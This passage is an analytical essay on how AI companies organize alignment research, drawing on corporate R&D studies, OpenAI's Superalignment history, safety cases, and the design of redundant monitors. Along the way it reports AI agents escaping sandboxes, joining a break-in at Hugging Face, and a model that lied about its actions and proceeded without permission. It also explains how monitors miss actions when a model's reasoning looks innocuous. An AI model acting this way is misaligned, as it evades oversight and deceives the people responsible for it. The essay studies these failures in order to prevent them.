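Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied how to divide many tasks between two workers. They concluded that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the rest, even if the two are equally good at everything. This result is a formal argument against asking the same people to fix failures before a launch and to look for failures that nobody has thought of.

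However, their result applies to individual jobs rather than departments. A product team could employ someone who does only exploratory research and whose pay and promotion don't depend on launches. A separate research unit can also reward the wrong thing. If it promotes people for the number of papers they publish, they will favour projects that are sure to produce one.

### What happened in industrial laboratories

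For decades, some large companies have funded research from headquarters and others from the divisions that sell products. *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge* (Argyres and Silverman, 2004) compared the patents of the two kinds of company and found that inventions from centralized research had a larger and broader influence on later technology.

Researchers measure an invention's breadth by the technical classes of the later patents that cite it. If those patents all belong to one class, the score is zero. If they are spread evenly over four classes, it is 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75. A company with high scores is producing ideas that people in other fields can use.

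But comparing different companies can't show what happens when one of them reorganizes. *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (Argyres, Rios and Silverman, 2019) therefore follows companies over time. It uses survey answers from 96 large American firms on how much of their research budget came from headquarters, and adds comparison firms for a total of 670 over 20 years. After a company centralized its budget, more of its inventors worked with new colleagues, and its patents drew on and influenced a wider range of technology, while little changed after a company decentralized.

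Moving alignment researchers into product teams is a kind of decentralization, and the study, taken at face value, gives little reason to expect harm from it. But only nine firms had moved more than 40 percentage points of their research budget from headquarters to the divisions, too few to rule out a substantial effect. Researchers may also keep working with former colleagues for years after a reorganization, which would delay any harm. And the study measured centralization by who controlled the budget, so an alignment researcher who sits with a product team but is funded by headquarters would count as centralized.

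Companies can have a commercial reason to decentralize research. Arora, Belenzon and Rios, in *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations*, also found that centralized research was more scientific and broader in scope, but that decentralized companies, which spent less on research and got fewer patents per dollar, had faster sales growth and higher market values. Shareholders might reasonably prefer decentralized companies, but that preference is a poor guide to alignment because a company's sales don't show the value of avoiding a disaster, especially one that would mostly have hurt other people.

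None of these studies shows that a central laboratory causes broader research. A company that already wants broad research may set up a central laboratory to do it. Centralized research was also more common in companies with complex technologies, whose patents might be broad however they organized their research. Argyres and his colleagues say that they can't establish causation.

Patents are also an odd measure of exploration, especially in alignment, where researchers rarely seek them. They record inventions that worked and that a company thought worth protecting, so they leave out the failed projects that make up most exploratory research.

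### Companies that stopped doing science

Many American companies kept their laboratories but did less science in them. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, linked 452,297 scientific articles to 4,068 listed companies between 1980 and 2006. Publishing declined while patenting increased. Much of the decline came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly, most of all on high-quality publications.

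Science remained useful to inventors. New patents relied on it as much as before, and the science they cited was no older. But investors and acquiring companies valued scientific publications less than they once had, while the value of patents did not fall. Arora and his colleagues think companies were benefiting less from doing the research themselves, although they can't rule out that research had become more expensive or that companies had stopped publishing some of it.

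*Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to foreign competition and to companies concentrating on fewer kinds of business. A company that sells many different things is more likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery. These links are also correlations, and the later version discusses possible causes without testing them.

DuPont had been cutting back on science for years before it reorganized its research. Its scientists published 749 articles in 1994 and 245 in 2015, a fall of two-thirds, according to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023). Over roughly the same period, its annual patents more than doubled. The company merged its central research organization with its engineering division in 2016, after most of the decline, so looking only at the merger and the lack of science afterwards could wrongly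 suggest that the merger was the cause.

Investors were part of the reason. In 2014 the hedge fund Trian attacked DuPont's research spending, and large cuts followed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* (2026) reports a study of many such campaigns, which compared targeted companies with similar untargeted ones before and after each campaign. The targeted companies published 14% to 20% fewer scientific articles over the next five years, with the sharpest drop in high-impact journals. Targeted drug companies also pursued fewer novel drugs and more close relatives of existing ones, although their total drug development didn't change.

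This is better evidence of crowding out than the patent studies because it has a comparison group and a clear event. Hedge funds choose their targets, so some of these companies might have cut their research anyway. But the pressure came from investors and could have the same effect wherever a company's researchers worked. AI companies that sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was preparing to do in 2026, may face the same pressure.

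### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

People often remember this as a promise of 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, which would have been far more. If a company has 100 units when it makes such a promise and acquires another 900 over the next four years, the promised 20 units are 2% of the total.

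The team did publish exploratory research that December, describing experiments in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, an approach Anthropic later gave to its AI agents. But in May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the computing power it had promised. People familiar with the team's work told him that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

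The sources were anonymous, but Leike publicly said much the same when he resigned that month. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Without OpenAI's own allocation figures, outsiders can't tell how far short the team fell.

Sutskever resigned at the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

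Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance staff that April, told Goldman in August that the number of people working on the safety of future, highly capable systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described "people sort of individually giving up". His count is an estimate by a critic of the company, and it excludes people working on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. He also couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. The company replied that it was proud of its record on safety.

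The story fits March's account, because a team whose work might produce results in four years was competing for chips with products that were already earning money. But it doesn't fit the claim that moving researchers into product teams causes crowding out. The team was separate, its co-leader was the chief scientist, and the company had publicly promised it resources. As at DuPont, the change of structure came late. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers elsewhere only after a shortage of computing power and then resignations.

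At least some of the researchers who left OpenAI stayed in the field. Leike went to Anthropic, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who is on Goldman's list of departures, helped write that company's August 2026 study of automated researchers. Exploratory research that one company loses can move to another, as long as some company still wants to fund it.

### More computing power, but for what?

The pressure on long-term work at OpenAI may not be limited to safety. Early in 2026 the Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. TechBriefly's summary of the report quotes Jerry Tworek, who had led the development of OpenAI's first reasoning model, as saying he was leaving to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that the company was still committed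 to long-term research and that working with real products speeds up learning. Neither side was talking about alignment in particular.

By August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new monitoring systems, Sam Altman said in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The company had put its safety teams under its research leadership only weeks earlier, so the reorganization didn't prevent the shift, but the break-in is a much more likely cause of it.

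OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which one of its employees joked was "superalignment achieved". This figure isn't comparable to the 20% promised in 2023, which was a share of the company's computing power. If the monitored work took up 30% of that power, monitoring it would take another 6%. The 2023 promise was also for research into unsolved problems, whereas monitoring mostly looks for known kinds of misbehaviour.

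Altman gave no separate figure for alignment research or for the exploratory part of it. A company can spend much more on safety while the exploratory share shrinks, particularly after an accident, when people want to prevent a repeat. thezvi warns against building safety work around whatever would have stopped the last incident.

Practical work can also turn up new research questions. Kokotajlo asked OpenAI what happens when a monitor catches an agent hacking during training. If the company discards that attempt, the training may favour agents that hack undetected. An OpenAI researcher replied that his colleagues were trying to be careful about this but still had many details to work out. The question is hard and open-ended, and it arose because the company was building a monitor for immediate use.

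### What do companies publish?

Budgets are secret, so researchers have counted papers instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people are using a product, such as bias.

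If commercial pressure were crowding out alignment research as a whole, its share of company papers should have fallen. Strauss and colleagues had the opposite worry, that companies were neglecting the harm their existing products might do. But "alignment" here covers both small improvements to RLHF and attempts to find hidden goals, so we can't tell from the count whether exploratory work is shrinking as a share of alignment research.

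Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) used finer categories in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to sort 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on model organisms, on safety when many AI systems interact, or on designing systems to be safe from the start. They doubted that companies would ever have much incentive to fill these gaps.

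They were too pessimistic about model organisms, since Anthropic ran its exercise with a planted hidden goal the following year. Their concern about interacting systems looks better founded now that OpenAI's agents have cooperated in the break-in at Hugging Face. More published research might not have prevented the break-in, but outsiders had already identified that kind of failure as neglected.

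Paper counts can also miss research that a company keeps private, a problem shared by the studies of corporate science. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who wanted to publish work about the risks of highly capable AI. If he is right, the number of papers could fall even if the research continued.

### When researchers choose nearer problems themselves

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, changed direction in 2025. They had been working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. In March they reported that the tool did worse than a simple probe at recognizing harmful requests, and they decided to give it less priority. In December the team's leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes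 their move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems where they could test their progress with existing models.

The team belonged to a research organization and changed direction for scientific reasons. Its ambitious approach had made disappointing progress, which is a good reason for a research team to drop an approach, and newer models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognizing tests. On a staff list, however, the change would look exactly like crowding out, because ambitious work with a distant payoff shrank while nearer, more measurable work grew.

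A sceptic could answer that researchers absorb the priorities of the company around them. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside an AI company. March's fast learners also adopt the official view without anyone ordering them to. Here, though, the researchers published the comparison with the simpler probe, so outsiders can check part of their reasoning. That makes the decision easier to trust than one a manager announces without evidence.

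### Can outsiders do the exploring?

If AI companies neglect exploratory research, universities, nonprofits and governments might do it instead. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. Some of the work doesn't need an advanced model. Researchers trying to define what a goal is can use mathematics, and the Stanford researchers who removed the separate reward model from RLHF tested their idea on fairly small models.

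Outsiders can also make discoveries with the access that any customer has. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's commercial service for customizing models to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. Few people had expected such narrow training to have such a broad effect.

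Outside researchers cannot study other questions without a company's help. Only OpenAI's staff could have seen its unreleased model spend an hour escaping from a sandbox. Small models are also an unreliable substitute for large ones. An outside group could not have run the test on Claude Sonnet 4 that cast doubt on one of the best ideas from Anthropic's automated researchers, so it might have kept believing in the idea.

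The history of industrial research gives another reason for doubt. Arora and Belenzon argue that corporate projects are hard to reproduce in universities and startups because they are larger and bring scientists and engineers together. The transistor needed physicists, chemists and metallurgists, and Bell Laboratories already had metallurgists who had learned to purify semiconductors while making parts for wartime radar. This partly supports putting alignment researchers close to the engineers who train models, but it also suggests that outsiders can't replace all the research a company stops doing.

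Companies also need their own researchers to make use of what outsiders find. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that inventors' use of novel science had declined, and that this decline was correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research. The correlation doesn't prove that the withdrawal caused the decline, but a causal link is plausible, because someone inside a company has to notice a strange result and see why it matters.

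OpenAI still had such people when Betley and his colleagues published their discovery. In June 2025 its researchers found that patterns of internal activity in the affected models helped explain the misbehaviour. Betley's team could not have done this analysis with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's customers can't see a model's activations.

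## Can mature methods move while open research stays separate?

OpenAI's researchers could follow up Betley's strange result because they had access to the affected models and time to study them. If a company moves all its alignment researchers into product teams, they may still have access to the models but no longer have time for this kind of study. One compromise is to hand each technique to the product teams when it is ready and keep the search for new ones in a unit with its own staff, budget and measures of success.

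### The ambidextrous organization

The management scholars Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly call a company that works this way an "ambidextrous organization". Its exploratory unit has its own procedures and culture, but the unit's head belongs to the same senior team as the people who run the existing business.

O'Reilly and Tushman's *The Ambidextrous Organization* compares 35 attempts at breakthrough products by 15 business units in nine industries. Fifteen attempts used ambidextrous units, and more than 90% of them succeeded. Seven stayed inside existing departments, and about a quarter of those succeeded. The nine attempts by cross-functional teams and the four by independent units without senior management support all failed.

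Eight attempts switched to an ambidextrous unit partway through, and seven of them did much better afterwards. Three moved away from one, and two of those did much worse. Comparing the same attempt before and after a change is more convincing than comparing different companies, but companies tend to reorganize projects that are going badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. The sample is also small. Because the definition of an ambidextrous unit includes close ties with senior management, a unit that lost its managers' support might be counted as "unsupported" rather than as an ambidextrous unit that failed.

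O'Reilly and Tushman found that ordinary departments did as well as ambidextrous units only when the new product was a direct substitute for an existing one. A new training method meant to replace RLHF is a direct substitute, so their evidence gives little reason to develop it separately. Research on hidden goals is not, because product teams have no existing method for it to replace.

Larger studies have found less dramatic results. *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) combined 114 studies of 33,492 organizations. It found that separate units help companies of all sizes balance exploration with exploitation, especially in high-technology industries, but that service firms do better without them. AI companies use advanced technology and sell a service, so the findings give them reasons both for and against separate units.

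Balancing the two doesn't necessarily make a company more successful. *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* (2013), another review of many studies, found stronger effects in studies that used people's impressions of performance. According to *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019), that review's average correlation was only 0.06, which would explain about 0.4% of the variation in performance. The evidence for better performance is weak, so the case for a separate unit has to rest on protecting exploration.

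### When nobody uses the results

USA Today launched its website in 1995 as an isolated unit on a different floor from the newspaper. By the end of the decade the site was making a small profit but growing slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of cash and lost talented staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team had similar trouble, even though the company's chief scientist co-led it.

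The head of the website wanted to separate from the newspaper completely, but Tom Curley, the publisher, decided that it was already too isolated. He kept the website's staff and culture separate but had the heads of the newspaper, the website and a new television operation meet every day. He also tied executives' bonuses to growth across all three and dismissed 40% of his executive team. O'Reilly and Tushman credit the new structure with the company's later success, but Curley changed so much at once that it is hard to tell which change helped.

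Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009) used data from 230 organizations in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*. They argue that having exploratory and established units side by side is not enough. In their data, separation helped through a senior team that worked well together and formal contacts between units. They also tested shared rewards for senior managers, but don't list these among the ways separation helped.

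That suits alignment research, because a shared bonus could do harm. If the head of alignment research earns more when the company grows, she has a reason to make her results useful to product teams, but also a reason not to find a problem that delays a launch. USA Today's website staff did not face this conflict, because they never had to judge whether the newspaper was safe.

Formal contacts don't have this drawback. A company could hold a monthly meeting where researchers present methods they think are ready. The product team would have to accept each one or explain in writing why not. Those explanations would also provide the record of rejected changes that outsiders need to tell whether a method has frozen.

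### Who can stop a release?

A company that sets up a separate research unit has decided only who invents the methods. It still has to decide who applies them, who reviews the product and who can stop a release. The table compares four arrangements in their simplest forms.

| Arrangement | Who invents | Who applies | Who reviews | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team with advisers in product teams | The central team, learning from product teams | Product teams | The central team | Senior managers, on the central team's advice |
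| Research unit that lends people to product teams | The research unit | Product teams, with borrowed researchers | Nobody, unless the company appoints someone | The product's managers |
| Full absorption with outside review | Product teams | Product teams | Outside assessors | Company managers, unless a contract or law gives assessors the power |
| Research funded outside the company | Universities, nonprofits and government institutes | Product teams, if they choose to | Nobody, unless the company appoints someone | Company managers, or a regulator where the law allows it |

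Microsoft's SDL is the model for the central team. Lipner and Howard write that its Final Security Review gave the product team and top management an overall picture of the software's security, rather than simply a pass or fail. The adviser also told the product's managers during development whether security was on schedule, so that the review would bring fewer surprises. The specialists' influence therefore depended on whether managers were willing to act on what they were told.

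Lending researchers suits techniques that are hard to write down, because the researchers bring the knowledge with them. But the loans can leave the research unit short of staff. If a company releases a model every three months, and its research unit of 20 lends four people to each release for a year, 16 of them will be on loan by the fourth release.

Full absorption with outside review protects the review but not exploration, because nobody has the job of looking beyond the next few launches. Outside funding protects researchers from the company's deadlines but often leaves them without access to the newest models. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which The Next Web says began in April 2026, tries to combine the two arrangements by inviting outside researchers to do independent work at the company. A fellow may get better access than other outsiders but depends on the company for it.

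None of the four gives researchers the power to stop a release unless someone grants it separately. At OpenAI in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations and management made the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, from research to use by employees to public release, with a safety review required before a model moves to the next stage.

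OpenAI did scrap a release that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is better evidence for OpenAI's integrated structure than the August delays, because the company found the problem in its own tests rather than through an attack that had already made headlines.

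This is still only one decision, and it was unusually easy. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after another escape. Customers already had a recent model, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Sam Altman said the new one wouldn't have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team distrusted.

### Google's Project Zero

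In software security, some exploratory research stayed separate even after companies had codified much of the work. Google set up Project Zero in 2014, ten years after Microsoft made the SDL mandatory. Its researchers look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' software, and don't ship a product of their own.

One of them, Jann Horn, was among the people who independently discovered Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018. These attacks exploit the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and they can reveal private data. A program could follow every rule about buffer overruns and still be exposed, because the weakness was in the processor. A team that only checked programs against known rules would probably not have found it.

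Project Zero also has a way to stop companies from ignoring its results. It reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, which normally has 90 days to fix it before the team publishes the details. An alignment unit couldn't copy this exactly, because many alignment failures have no known fix and publishing a way round a safeguard could help criminals. But a company could give its product teams 90 days to respond to a research finding, and send any unanswered finding to the board.

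The case is less encouraging for research without clear measures of success. A security researcher can demonstrate a flaw by exploiting it, and the software's maker can repeat the demonstration. Someone studying what it means for a model to have a goal has no comparable demonstration.

### Handing over a misuse classifier

Suppose researchers have built a classifier that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons, and a product team is about to take it over. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

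Before the handover, the company wants to know that the classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless conversations and misses fewer than 5% of attacks. The researchers run it on 20,000 harmless conversations and it blocks 10, or 0.05%, so they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.085%. People who didn't help build the classifier then write 400 attacks. It misses 12, or 3%, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 4.8%. The classifier passes both tests, though the second result only covers attacks like those 400.

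A named manager in the product team now owns the classifier. Her team runs it, pays for the computing power and handles complaints. She can make it stricter but needs the central team's approval to make it more lenient, because she will see many more false alarms than real ones. If a million conversations a day include 100 dangerous requests, the classifier will stop about 97 of those and about 500 harmless conversations. About five in six alarms will therefore be false, and each will give a customer a reason to complain.

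The handover agreement also sets two conditions for reopening the research question. Testers write 100 new attacks each month, and the problem goes back to the researchers if the classifier misses at least eight of them or if someone discovers a single jailbreak that works on most questions. If the classifier still misses 3% of attacks, it will miss eight or more in only about 1% of months. If the rate has risen to 10%, there is a 79% chance that it will miss at least eight. While the researchers work on the problem, the product team keeps the classifier running and adds temporary restrictions.

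Finally, the approval lapses after six months or when the company replaces the model, whichever comes first. The classifier keeps running, because switching it off would leave the product with less protection, but the company can no longer count it as a safeguard when deciding whether to release a model. To renew the approval, the team must repeat both tests with new examples.

The date requires the product team to show that the method still works, rather than leaving a researcher who thinks it is outdated to persuade a busy team to replace it. Renewal could become a formality if the product team reused the original 400 attacks, so the central team should commission new ones.

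A method for finding hidden goals wouldn't qualify for such a handover today, because tests with planted goals don't show how often it would miss goals that arose by accident.

### Can rules leave the method open?

The handover depends on an error rate. A company that made rules only for dangers with a known error rate would have none for many of the dangers that worry alignment researchers most.

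OpenAI's safety policy had something like this gap. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) separated "tracked" capabilities, for which the company had mature evaluations, from "research" ones, for which it was still developing them. The tracked capabilities were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and a model that reached the "high" level in any of them needed safeguards before release. The research list included acting autonomously for long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, and undermining safeguards. One criterion for moving a capability onto the tracked list was that its risk could be measured.

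This is a sensible way to decide what to codify, but the dangers on the research list had no equivalent threshold. OpenAI tracked the kind of hacking skill its agents used against Hugging Face, but the agents' tendency to bypass safeguards was closer to the dangers on the research list. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

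A safety case could fill the gap, because it requires developers to make an argument even when they have no standard test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

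A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not reach the internet during training". The developer divides it into smaller claims: the sandbox has no way out, a monitor would notice an attempt, and somebody would stop the run in time. Each needs evidence, which for the sandbox might be that a team of models spent a week trying to escape and failed. A reviewer can question each step, for example by asking whether anyone tested the service that delivers software packages, which an OpenAI agent had used to reach the internet some weeks before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

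In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring such documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this training, not to deployment.

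Some of the guidelines set a goal and leave the method open. For instance, developers should track whether a model recognizes tests and set a threshold for blocking the model, but they can choose how to measure this. Other guidelines prescribe the method. Automated graders must not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide it. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them later. Being strict about records is reasonable, since a better alignment method is unlikely to need editable ones. The rule about graders might need to change, because it rests on current ideas about monitoring.

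Anthropic's 2025 policy had left the choice of method even more open. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes it as requiring an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. A researcher with an entirely new method could satisfy that requirement.

But a requirement this open also allows weak methods. A developer could support the claim that a model has no hidden goals by citing an audit method that found a planted goal in three out of four attempts. The argument would be clear and well structured, but the evidence would be thin. A long argument can also be weaker than it looks. If it has five independent steps, all necessary and each 95% likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 77% chance of holding. And a company that has already decided to train the model can choose the evidence that suits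 it.

A safety case is most useful when its reader wants to find mistakes and can delay the run. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. thezvi, who often criticizes the company, wasn't sure OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if the company implemented it fully.

Altman and Greg Brockman later suggested a similar rule for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit, and the standards would cover different technical approaches. OpenAI favours setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity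 figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

The proposal could therefore leave safety methods open but lock in the metric. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. If that body adopts perplexity, it could also set a date for that choice to expire.

### Why keep a method that does worse?

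A company that allows several methods may still end up using only the one that scores best. Reis and La Cava (2026) argue for keeping several dissimilar alignment methods in use, mainly because similar methods tend to fail together.

Many companies rely on layers of protection, hoping that one will work when another doesn't. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) point out that extra layers would add no protection if every technique failed under the same conditions. To examine this risk, they compare seven alignment techniques against seven ways the techniques could fail.

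Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But suppose both monitors read the model's written reasoning, and for 5% of dangerous actions the model writes nothing suspicious, so both fail together. If the rest of their misses are unrelated, about 5.3% get past both. Adding a third monitor of the same kind only reduces this to 5.0%.

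A cruder third monitor could ignore the reasoning and watch only which files and websites the model uses. It would miss 30% of dangerous actions, three times as many as either of the first two, but for reasons unrelated to theirs, so only 1.6% would get past all three. It would add far more protection than another monitor like the first two.

This is a reason to fund a method that looks worse, even if it never catches up. A product team that has to cut computing costs is likely to drop the crude monitor first. The company could prevent this by scoring each monitor on how many dangerous actions it catches that the others miss, as well as on its overall accuracy.

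Nobody knows exactly how much two methods' failures overlap. Testers can count the known attacks that defeat both, but a future model may expose a shared weakness that no test has revealed. Each extra method also costs money and produces false alarms, so at some point adding another isn't worthwhile.

### Is there time to wait?

AI companies release models so often that product teams may not be able to wait for mature methods. Microsoft faced a similar problem, so it required teams to use provisional methods and revised them every six months. Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that the process was unlikely ever to be perfect or to stop changing.

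Microsoft also had a quick way to check whether provisional methods were helping. When outsiders reported a flaw in existing software, the company tested whether the same attack would work on the version still in development. For Windows XP Service Pack 2, it found that security changes it had already planned would block a significant number of the attacks reported against earlier versions. An AI company can test whether its current model's failures recur in the next model before release. This takes much less time than developing a new evaluation, but it only covers failures already seen.

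However, Microsoft had more time between releases. Major versions of Windows Server came out about three or more years apart, which allowed at least six revisions of the SDL between them. A company that released a model every two months would have to revise its methods every ten days to keep the same ratio. Microsoft could also fix flaws after release, so when a provisional method failed, the result was usually a patch. Provisional methods are therefore a poor choice for preventing failures that no later version could correct.

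Companies can also slow down. OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incidents. But OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. So how long a company can wait for a method to mature depends partly on whether its rivals wait too.
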